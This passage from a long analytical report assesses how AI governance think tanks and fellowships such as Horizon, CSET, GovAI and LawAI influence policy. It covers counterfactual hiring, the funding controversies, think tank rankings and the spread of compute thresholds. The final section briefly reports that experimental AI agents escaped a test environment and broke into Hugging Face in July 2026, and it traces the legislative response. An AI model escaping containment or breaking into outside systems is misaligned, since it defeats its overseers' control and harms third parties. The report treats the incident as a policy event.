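Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap then shrank but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the program began. The gap did not arise simply because fellows were more likely to have a job of any kind, since finalists had found work elsewhere, most often in universities and schools, professional services and other private companies.

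Even so, 57% of the finalists also went on to work in government. A program that takes credit for every alumnus in government will therefore overstate its impact.

The 30-point estimate may be somewhat high. If selectors favored people who were already becoming more committed to government work, the gap would have grown even without the fellowship. Linos and colleagues could not tell why fellows stayed, though some fellowships allow the host agency to hire fellows directly at the end.

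The study also doesn't answer the questions about policy, because it recorded whether people held a government job, at any level, but not what they did there. If a fellow took a post that an equally capable applicant would otherwise have filled, the study counts a gain even though the government is no better staffed.

Over 90% of Horizon alumni moved into full-time roles in policy and government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, a repost of Horizon's call for applicants for 2027. This figure looks stronger than the Harvard one, but it covers a broader outcome, because "policy" presumably includes think tanks.

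If 57 of every 100 Horizon fellows would have found such work anyway, the fellowship would account for about 33 of the 90. The real effect could be larger, because Horizon recruits technical specialists who often have better-paid options. Founders Pledge points out that less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government, but that baseline is too low because very few of them apply for a policy fellowship.

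All the fellows whom Founders Pledge interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Similarly, UKRI (2024), the British public research funder, published an evaluation that called its first policy fellowships "very successful" and drew on interviews with 18 of the 24 fellows. But fellows can only guess what they would have done without the program. Horizon could get better evidence by also tracking its rejected finalists. If 90% of fellows and 57% of rejected finalists worked in policy, about 30 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

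CSET's most prominent cases are its founding director, Jason Matheny, and Benjamin Buchanan, who ran its CyberAI project. Matheny had already led IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, so he was a plausible choice for the White House even without CSET. The center probably mattered more for Buchanan. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records released under the Freedom of Information Act showing that Matheny brought Buchanan into the administration through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. But Buchanan was also a Georgetown professor, and another official might have recruited him for his expertise.

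### The alternative candidate

When a Senate office takes on a Horizon fellow to work on AI, Horizon pays, so the office might otherwise have had nobody in the role. In that case, everything useful the fellow does counts toward Horizon's impact. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, gave an example from outside AI in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). A fellow helped run the health department's program of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. If the Senate office later gives its fellow a permanent job, it will usually have turned down another candidate, and then only the difference between what the two would achieve counts.

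The other candidate may well know less about AI. When Zwetsloot was recruiting for CSET in 2019, it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to take a risk on technical experts with no policy experience. Government offices probably face the same choice. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a leading critic of funded fellows, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. But a technical expert who is new to politics may be worse than an experienced aide at getting a bill through committee.

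Evaluators seldom learn who would have filled a post if the fellow or former staff member had not taken it. Before a fellow starts, evaluators could ask the host office whom it would otherwise have chosen and which tasks it would have dropped without a fellow. They would also need to subtract the value of the work the person gave up from their estimate of impact. For example, CSET lost its director and the head of a research project when Matheny and Buchanan went to the White House.

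### Discretion and how people use it

According to Horizon's notice, the host organization fully supervises and directs a fellow's work, and the offices that answered Bordelon's questions described limited roles. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said the fellow in his office, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. However, an Open Philanthropy web page had listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks, and photographs show at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Attending a meeting is weak evidence of influence, but an aide who writes a first draft can affect the final text even under close supervision.

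The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two profiles on Horizon's website that mention export controls. One fellow had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. An evaluator therefore cannot rule out that the office would have written the same bill with a different aide.

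Matheny and Buchanan had much more discretion. Matheny oversaw White House policy on technology and national security, and the news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports to China. This is far stronger evidence of personal influence than exists for any Horizon fellow, but it does not show how much of that influence CSET deserves credit for.

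CSET's influence through Buchanan depends partly on what he learned there. The export controls fit CSET's research on the chip supply chain, but Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He might have pursued the same policy without CSET, and CSET may have hired him because he already held these views.

Horizon says its part-time training, which lasts about ten weeks, teaches fellows no policy positions. Fellows have since audited AI tools for equity, worked on technology infrastructure in Africa and studied biotechnology research in Russia. A donor concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from AI should therefore count only some of their work.

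Horizon's assurance that hosts direct the fellows also limits how much policy change it can claim. If fellows do only what their hosts would have done anyway, they are not steering policy for a donor, but they are also not changing it much. They may still help an office do what it already wanted to do more competently, which has some value if the office's goals are good.

### The dispute over funded fellows

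In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows in the offices of Heinrich, Young and Mike Rounds, the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for advanced AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

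Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest and argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. Other critics feared the fellows would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes.

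In July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four federal agencies about the issue. His letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) began with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House announced that agencies had finished everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work and pointed out that agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the federal personnel office.

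Senator Cruz cited press reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded his associates' posts in the White House science office, and a report that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. In Cruz's view, the executive order protected established companies by imposing burdens that new ones would struggle to bear. He concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to keep out competitors. That September he wrote to Matheny, by then the head of the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he asked for an account of RAND's part in drafting the order and the names of all its staff and fellows who had worked with or for the government.

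The argument from the hiring figures is weak, because Cruz himself listed other ways agencies could have met their deadlines, such as pausing projects or giving existing employees more work. But he asked for useful evidence, including each borrowed person's title, office, AI-related work and written agreement.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner added documents about Buchanan's appointment. Its argument connects four facts: Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the administration, Buchanan worked on the chip controls, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. But Anthropic's support in 2025 does not show that the company asked for the controls in 2022, or that anyone adopted them for its benefit.

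The documents also weaken part of the charge. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, covered his salary.

The critics' accounts are less independent than they appear because they draw on Bordelon's reporting. Cruz cited Bordelon's article as his source for the concern about funders, and the Washington Examiner quoted Cruz. The Examiner's separate article on Horizon repeated Stretton's remarks to Bordelon. The records of Buchanan's appointment are the main new evidence since 2023.

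Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. CSET told Bordelon that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Horizon said it did not send fellows to particular offices. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. He did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy.

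Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became a separate organization. The spokesperson also denied any financial motive. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity.

### Access, selection and direction

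Records and interviews provide good evidence that people with ties to Open Philanthropy's grantees had access to government. They show where these people worked and, in some cases, who paid them. But their jobs and salaries would look the same whether or not a donor was telling them what to do. The claim that donors directed them has therefore passed only what process tracing calls a hoop test, meaning that the evidence is consistent with the claim but does not confirm it.

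Better evidence that donors direct fellows would be a donor's message to a fellow about a particular bill, a grant that depended on support for a policy, or a fellow who lost funding after disagreeing. Bordelon, Cruz and the Washington Examiner report no such evidence. The Examiner acknowledged that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean that CSET's donors had dictated their views.

A donor can also influence policy without giving instructions, by helping people who already agree with the donor to enter government. The evidence that this happened at Horizon is mixed. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Someone close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows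 disagreed about export controls and effective altruism, and some have publicly criticized predictions of an AI catastrophe. Horizon could test for selection by surveying applicants' views before choosing among them and comparing those it accepted with those it rejected.

A donor could have a large counterfactual impact just by selecting fellows. That could also justify the complaint that wealthy people's preferences carry extra weight in policy, even if every fellow followed the rules and answered only to the host. The more serious accusation, that fellows served their funders' financial interests, needs evidence that funders directed them.

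### After a change of administration

A new president may undo what officials achieved under the last one. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and with it much of whatever borrowed staff had contributed. In May 2025 his administration also withdrew a worldwide licensing scheme for chip exports from Biden's last days in office, but the export controls of October 2022 survived the change of president. The Washington Examiner calls the withdrawn scheme "the rule restricting chip exports", which could suggest that it was the only one.

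Suppose an official writes a rule two years before a new president takes office. If that president has a 50% chance of withdrawing it immediately and otherwise keeps it for a full four-year term, the rule will be in force for an average of four of those six years (2 + 0.5 × 4). If Congress had passed the same rule as a law with a 10% chance of immediate repeal, the average would be 5.6 years (2 + 0.9 × 4). A fellow in Congress may therefore help produce something more durable, but most bills never pass.

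People also leave government. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, after about 15 months. The Revolving Door Project monitors ties between government and business. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 former senior officials who now work for AI companies or related firms. The project expects such people to hold power again under a future Democratic president, but does not say what share of all senior officials the list represents. The list shows that a placement can also lead to a company gaining an employee who knows how to influence the government.

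Horizon has placed fellows with both parties. The Washington Examiner counted nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A change of president would therefore disrupt the program less than it would a network within one administration, though former fellows who work for a member of Congress lose their jobs if that member loses an election.

Donors should also be careful about applying the eight-year effect in the Harvard study to new fellows. In 2025 the Trump administration closed one of the four programs studied, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, which Linos discussed in a Harvard Kennedy School interview. Earlier fellows entered a government more willing to keep them. Separate figures for Horizon's executive-branch alumni before and after January 2025 would help show how much its 90% rate depends on who is president.

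## Rankings, media visibility and organizations' own claims

Many donors and journalists want a quicker way to assess an organization than reading a sample of citations. They can look it up in a ranking, count how often newspapers mention it, or read what it reports about itself. An indicator's usefulness depends on its validity, or how well it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Evaluators can check whether an indicator gives higher scores to organizations with more influence, whether repeated measurements give similar results unless something has really changed, and whether it is hard for an organization to raise its score without gaining influence. An indicator can pass one check and fail another. For example, the number of letters in a think tank's name is the same at every count but doesn't measure influence.

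### The Global Go To Think Tank Index

The best-known ranking was the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann started at the University of Pennsylvania in 2006. People in the field first nominated think tanks and then voted on the nominees. According to *Envelope, Please* (Roodman and Clark, 2012), about 1,500 people nominated more than 5,300 think tanks in the 2011 round. Nearly 800 advisers on 30 panels then ranked them by region, by field and in categories such as "Greatest Impact on Public Policy".

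The process later grew much larger. The *2019 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* (McGann, 2020) gives the number of people invited as 68,191 on one page and 45,969 on the next. Close to 4,000 completed at least part of the survey, a response rate of about 6% or 9%, depending on which figure is right. Those invited included 1,865 of the program's interns but only 1,295 think tank presidents.

The survey had 56 questions and took an average of 12 minutes and 19 seconds, or about 13 seconds per question. People who skipped most questions may have spent longer on the rest, but few can have had time to compare what the nominees had achieved. Respondents probably chose names they recognized. McGann acknowledged that the program had no field research, budget or staff, but said the number of participants made him confident in the results. Having more participants makes the survey a more precise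 measure of reputation, but not of influence.

The 2019 edition introduced a list of the best AI think tanks, which McGann described as organizations at the cutting edge of emerging technology. The accompanying essay praised the Brookings Institution for studying the effects of new technologies and the Urban Institute for its data science, including an analysis of Chicago residents' tweets. A high place on the list could therefore mean that a think tank studied how to govern AI or that it used advanced software to study something else.

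*Measuring Think Tank Performance* (Clark and Roodman, 2013) summarizes the main criticisms of the index. Critics complained that it defined "think tank" unclearly, did not disclose who voted, and contained tallying errors. They also doubted that anyone could identify the "top" think tank among such different organizations. Clark and Roodman worried that think tanks could rise fastest by campaigning for votes, or even trading them with each other.

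The published reports also contain signs of carelessness. A copy of the Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program's *2015 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* includes corrections up to January 2017. The 2019 edition credits a panel of "over 1,796" institutions and experts, and McGann's *2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report* repeats the same number.

In *Heritage Mourns the Loss of James McGann* (2021), Edwin Feulner of the Heritage Foundation said the rankings created "friendly competition" that pushed think tanks to improve. But voters did not record their reasons, so a think tank that fell ten places could not find out what to improve.

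McGann died on 29 November 2021. In the Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program's *Obituary — Dr. James G. McGann*, the executive board promised to continue his work. However, the program's website still directs readers to the 2020 edition of the index, published in January 2021, and there seems to be no later one. Any organization that still advertises its place in the index is quoting opinions from 2020 or earlier.

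### An index of public attention

Clark and Roodman worked at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank that the Penn index also ranked. They built an alternative from five counts: social media followers, web traffic, links from other websites, mentions in the news, and scholarly citations. For each count, a think tank received:

Score = 5 × (think tank's figure ÷ average for the group)

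The overall score is the average of the five scores. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, which nobody could do with the Penn votes. But the scores have no upper limit, so one very high count can decide the result. Among 18 US think tanks, Heritage came first with 17.4 and Brookings second with 11.9. Heritage had 765,655 followers, about seven times the average, which gave it a social media score of 36.5. If Clark and Roodman had left out social media, Brookings would have led Heritage 14.4 to 12.6.

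Dividing by budget changes the order even more.

| Think tank | Annual spending | Rank by total profile | Rank by profile per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation | $80.4 million | 1 | 5 |
| Brookings Institution | $88.9 million | 2 | 11 (tied) |
| Cato Institute | $23.6 million | 3 | 1 |
| RAND Corporation | $266.9 million | 6 | 18 |
| Center for a New American Security | $5.2 million | 17 | 3 |

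A donor could use this table to argue for or against almost any of the five. Think tanks also choose the version of the ranking that suits them. The Cato Institute's *Cato Tops New U.S. Think Tanks Rankings* calls profile per dollar the "main category". In a post titled *Bragging by the President* (2013), the Center for Global Development's president celebrated its second place per dollar, behind Cato, in a separate list of 23 development think tanks.

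Clark and Roodman made the more modest claim that their index showed which think tanks were best at "garnering public attention", not which did the best work or had the most effect on policy. They left out private meetings and other contact with policymakers, where they thought influence was often concentrated, because the data would be laborious or impossible to collect. They also admitted that their choice of measures favored their employer, which relied heavily on public outreach, over think tanks that put more effort into relationships with officials. The same measures would put LawAI at a disadvantage because they would not count its private briefings.

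Google News gave different totals from month to month, so Clark and Roodman used a paid news database instead. They counted followers on a single day in January 2013, and suspected that the presidential election two months earlier had helped think tanks working on domestic policy.

Colleagues repeated the exercise with 2014 data. According to the Center for Global Development (2015), the top four development think tanks per dollar were Cato, Brookings, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for Global Development. All four had been in the top five the first time. The one that dropped out, the South African Institute of International Affairs, had owed about 70% of its earlier score to scholarly citations. The index therefore seems fairly repeatable, except where a small think tank's rank depends on a few well-cited publications.

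Think tanks can manipulate measures of their visibility. A think tank can advertise to gain followers, and the software that counted scholarly citations did not automatically exclude a think tank's citations of its own work.

### Visibility and expertise

Media attention may be a poor guide to the quality of an organization's research. Researchers at Indiana University's Center for Evaluation and Education Policy scored education think tanks and similar groups on their media influence and their expertise in education research. Their report, *The Role of Think Tanks in Education Policymaking* (2024), found a weak relationship "at best" between the two. The Manhattan Institute and the Center for Education Reform had far more media influence than their expertise would suggest, while the Learning Policy Institute had a lot of expertise but little media influence.

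Clark and Roodman's data on 18 US think tanks show a similar pattern. The correlation between the think tanks' rankings by news mentions and by scholarly citations is only 0.04, where 1 would mean an identical order. Brookings came first on both. Heritage was third for news mentions but 15th for citations, while the Center for Global Development was last for news mentions but fourth for citations.

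Both comparisons use scholarly standards, so they may undervalue practical knowledge, such as how to draft a bill that a committee will accept. They also compare visibility with expertise, not with effects on policy. A think tank with weak research and many television appearances might still change laws, although Abelson found that media counts were often a poor guide to influence too. The safest conclusion is that donors should not use press coverage to find good research to fund.

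Media coverage also depends on current events. In late 2025, LawAI's director of US policy spoke to CNN, the Financial Times, Politico and NBC about an executive order aimed at state AI laws. A count of LawAI's media mentions would show a sharp rise, but much of it would be due to the order.

### Surveys of think tanks

Asking think tanks directly could reveal private briefings and phone calls that outside counts leave out. In a 2025 survey by On Think Tanks, 70% of participating think tanks claimed direct influence on policy, a little below the 77% mentioned earlier. Neither figure measures counterfactual impact. Think tanks with a success to report may also have been more willing to take part.

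A think tank can wrongly believe it has had influence. Damien King, who runs the Caribbean Policy Research Institute in Jamaica, told a 2025 conference that a minister had enthusiastically endorsed one of the institute's reports but implemented none of its recommendations over the next seven years. If the institute had answered a survey in the week of the endorsement, it could reasonably have reported a success.

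Think tanks also have a financial reason to exaggerate their influence. Murray Weidenbaum, who wrote a book about Washington think tanks, concluded that none is as influential as it claims to be, especially when it writes to its funders. John Hamre of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted by On Think Tanks, compared policy successes to a celebrity's baby whom several men claimed to have fathered, but noted that no DNA test can show who was responsible for a policy.

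For *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (2023), Bressan and Hoxtell interviewed think tank staff around the world about how they measure their own work. Both authors are at the Global Public Policy Institute, itself a think tank, and the German development ministry paid for the study. No interviewee claimed that their whole measurement system was useful, and most doubted the value of at least some of the figures they collected. Many think tanks tracked publications, website visits and followers, which gave some indication of how the organization was running but little indication of its impact.

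The interviewees faced the familiar problems of long delays and shared credit, and they also had little money for evaluation. Funders were often unwilling to pay for it, even though organizations did it partly because funders demanded it. Bressan and Hoxtell recommend regularly asking officials for feedback and analyzing failures as well as successes. They also warn that even a well-designed evaluation system cannot replace good staff and good research.

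These interviews make the 70% figure harder to accept at face value. If staff who had thought about measurement distrusted their own numbers, a yes-or-no survey answer deserves little weight. Some think tanks may still have good evidence for a particular success without a general system for measuring impact.

Speakers at the 2025 conference argued that think tanks should stop treating the adoption of their recommendations as the main sign of success and look instead at trust, coalitions and shifts in public debate. They had a good case against counting outputs. ODI Global, a British think tank, cut its annual publications by more than half to concentrate on fewer subjects, which a count would record as a decline. But outsiders would find trust even harder to verify than adoption. And if a think tank may count a rejected recommendation as a contribution to the debate, almost nothing could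 show that it had failed.

### Two annual reports

GovAI's and LawAI's reports for 2025 contain claims of very different kinds. The table sorts some of them into outputs and outcomes.

| Claim | Type | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI published 28 papers and reports | Output | Yes, from the published list |
| GovAI hosted 81 fellows | Output | Only partly, since few outsiders know who attended |
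| GovAI gave frontier developers feedback on their safety frameworks | Output | No, because the report names neither the companies nor the advice |
| About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later | Outcome | Not without the alumni database |
| LawAI's director testified to the European Parliament | Output | Yes, from the parliament's recording |
| LawAI commented on a draft report on AI policy in California | Output | Yes, from the published comments |
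| Two former LawAI scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025 | Outcome | Probably, if LawAI named them |
| LawAI's memos on the proposed moratorium were "widely circulated" | Outcome | Only the press coverage |
| LawAI "contributed significantly" to carrying out the EU's AI rules | Outcome | Not without evidence from officials |

Even organizations' lists and counts of their own outputs need careful reading. GovAI's list of 28 outputs includes a paper with 44 authors and the International AI Safety Report, which had many contributors, two of them GovAI staff. The number of fellows is 81 in the main text of GovAI's report but 74 in the director's opening letter. The two figures may use different definitions, but the report contains no explanation.

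Spending per publication is a misleading measure of productivity. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, or about $425,000 per listed publication. LawAI spent $5.1 million and reported more than 30 publications, or at most $170,000 each. But GovAI spent much of its money on a fellowship program much larger than LawAI's, so LawAI is not necessarily two and a half times as productive.

The 60% figure for alumni must describe earlier groups, since no 2025 fellow had been out of the program for a full year when GovAI wrote the report. GovAI more than doubled the number of fellows in 2025, so the rate for the new groups could be quite different. Like Horizon's placement rate, the 60% figure lacks a comparison group.

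Some of LawAI's strongest claims are the hardest to test. The report says LawAI became the "go-to advisor" on several legal questions about the moratorium, but not who described it that way. Congressional staff could confirm whether they relied on LawAI's memos, and a few named examples would make the claim far more useful to a donor.

The California episode is much easier to investigate. In April 2025, LawAI sent comments recommending substantive changes to a draft report by a state working group on frontier AI. LawAI's annual report says it was satisfied with the final version, which appeared in June. This wording does not claim credit for the result. An evaluator could compare the draft with the final version, as described earlier, and look for changes that only LawAI had requested.

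Neither organization presents evidence of impact in the strict sense. LawAI comes closest by saying that its interviews with journalists improve public debate, but it does not explain how anyone could verify this.

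## Agenda-setting and the slow spread of ideas

Research can influence policy long before there is a draft to compare with the final text, by changing which risks officials worry about and which solutions they think of. Evaluators who study this kind of agenda-setting mostly draw on the American scholars John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the top of the political agenda, and Carol Weiss, who studied how officials use research.

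### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon describes communities of researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts who try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making* reproduces the passage. Kingdon compares these ideas to molecules in a "primeval soup". Specialists float a proposal, revise it after criticism and float it again. He calls this process "softening up", and it can take years. Most new proposals combine old ones, which makes it hard to credit any one author.

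These ideas form the policy stream. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, and a political stream contains conditions such as the national mood. The three streams run separately until a "policy window" opens, a short period in which someone can join them. Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", in a line quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*.

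Research organizations need to have a solution ready when a problem gets officials' attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that officials often turn to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and that most windows of opportunity for policy change close unused.

Kingdon's account predicts that the solutions adopted after a crisis will usually be older than the crisis, and that a well-prepared proposal will make no progress until the problem and the politics are right. Two kinds of evidence would count against it: a series of major laws whose main provisions nobody had suggested beforehand, and signs that legislatures adopt ideas at the same rate whether or not anyone is paying attention.

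The theory is hard to refute because a policy window is easy to see after a law has passed. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, but they report criticism that researchers use its terms inconsistently. An evaluator could define a window in advance, for example as any month in which the number of committee hearings on AI triples, and then count how many windows closed without a law.

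The Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* advises funders that research that only defines a problem is less likely to succeed than research combined with advocacy for a proposal. A think tank's counterfactual impact may therefore depend on whether someone else is doing the advocacy.

### Weiss's "enlightenment"

Kingdon's entrepreneurs know what they want officials to adopt, whereas Weiss was interested in research that changes how officials think without anyone pressing a proposal on them. She called this the "enlightenment function" of research. Carrie Conaway, recommending Weiss's 1977 essay on the subject, quotes her view that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticize the usual picture, in which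 an official has a question, looks for research and applies the answer.

In *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), Weiss reports interviews that she and her colleagues conducted with 155 senior officials in federal, state and local mental health agencies. When asked whether they consciously used social science research in reaching decisions, only 7% of the officials described a specific use. Half described general uses, such as keeping up with their field. Another 10% said they used research but could not say how, 22% said they did not use it consciously, and 11% said they never used it.

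Many of the 22% thought research had affected them anyway. One said that what you read "becomes a part of your experience". Weiss believed these answers given the rest of the interviews, though she admitted that a skeptic might dismiss them as politeness.

Many officials also denied making decisions at all. In trial interviews, a question about decisions made people so uncomfortable that the team asked about "the main functions of your job" instead. In Weiss's view, policies often build up from small steps in many offices, a process she called "decision accretion". There may be no single moment at which an evaluator could look for a report's effect.

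The wording of a question can make research seem much more or less influential. When Weiss's team asked officials to name a useful study, 72% named one, about ten times the share who described a specific use. But some had just taken a title off the bookshelf. Another 15% mentioned looking for research to back up their arguments, often over budgets. One official said that preparing congressional testimony was the only time "I give a damn about references". If that attitude is common, officials will cite research most when they are trying to persuade someone else.

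Weiss's account predicts that officials who have absorbed a body of research will define a problem differently from similar officials who have not, even if neither group can name a source. Finding no difference would count against the account, as would finding that officials' views had changed before the research appeared. An evaluator would expect to find no trace of the research whether officials had absorbed it or nobody had read it, so the lack of a trace has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is not evidence for enlightenment.

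Her mental health officials were specialists who treated research as continuing education. A legislator who deals with AI between votes on farming and taxes probably reads much less research, so in AI governance, ideas are more likely to spread this way among agency experts and committee staff.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, so it is a convenient way to decide which models a rule should cover.

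Researchers were measuring training compute years before it appeared in AI regulation. In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published a larger dataset in 2022. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed ways to verify that developers were following rules on large training runs. That July, GovAI's Markus Anderljung and coauthors from several institutions, including AI companies, discussed compute thresholds in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

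President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The research came first, so the claim that it influenced the order passes a hoop test.

There are also plausible routes into the White House. Buchanan wrote a 2020 CSET paper that treated computing power as one of the three main ingredients of AI, and by the time of the order he was the White House's special adviser on AI. Politico reported that RAND, by then led by CSET's former director Matheny, had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements.

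But officials could have arrived at a compute threshold without think tanks. US export rules in the 1990s limited sales of computers by how many operations they could perform per second, and the 2022 chip controls also used performance thresholds. OpenAI's leaders had publicly suggested a compute threshold for international oversight in May 2023. Governance researchers probably helped make training compute seem a natural thing to regulate. Crediting them with the order's particular figure would require a dated document that proposed it and evidence that the drafters used it.

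In Europe, the parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 contained duties for foundation models but no compute threshold. The political agreement that December included a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The threshold entered the negotiations between those dates, and European officials could read the American order during that period. They may have borrowed the idea from it, but they appear to have set the level themselves, since theirs is lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

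The evidence of copying is much better in the American states.

| Rule | Operations | Additional test |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Officials can also designate models on other grounds |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |

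Both California bills repeat the order's phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which their drafters are very unlikely to have come up with independently. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. However, a legislative lawyer could have copied the phrase from the order without reading any research. A think tank that influenced the order can claim some indirect credit for the state laws, but the matching words don't show that it influenced the states directly.

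The order lasted less than 15 months, but its threshold remains in state law. An evaluator who stopped looking when President Trump revoked the order would have missed what may be the work's most durable result.

### Independent audits

The think tank report in the earlier examples was imaginary, but the idea of outside audits has a real history. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and many coauthors, recommended a task force to study third-party auditing of AI systems. Four years later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final version left out the requirement. In 2026 the proposal advanced again, in Illinois's SB 315 and in California's new AI laws.

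This resembles Kingdon's "softening up", in which a proposal fails, changes and comes back. California's legislators had already voted for audits in 2024, so the connection between their earlier and later bills is fairly direct. Illinois could have taken the idea from California, from researchers or from the companies' voluntary commitments to outside testing.

Legislators could also have thought of audits without a think tank's help, because audits are a familiar way to have an outsider check a company's claims. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited. A 2021 New York City law requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

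Shared details would again be better evidence of influence. An evaluator could check whether SB 1047 and SB 315 match earlier research on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and how many of the findings the developer must publish.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the companies disclosed the incident. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act the same day. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

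The witnesses at a later Senate hearing on "rogue AI" included the president of METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, and the chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests them for deception. This information comes from the newsletter thezvi, whose author is sympathetic to the witnesses' concerns. In a statement for the hearing, Alex Turner called for whistleblower protections, rapid incident reports and containment of models from the start of training.

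Most of these ideas already existed in some form.

| Proposal in 2026 | Earlier version | Who backed the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| A kill switch | The shutdown requirement in SB 1047, 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener, with sponsors including Encode and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm |
| The amended FRONTIER Act | An earlier text of the bill | Unclear |
| A slowdown | The open letter of March 2023 calling for a six-month pause | The Future of Life Institute |
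| Incident reports and whistleblower protections | SB 53, 2025 | Wiener, with sponsors including Encode |

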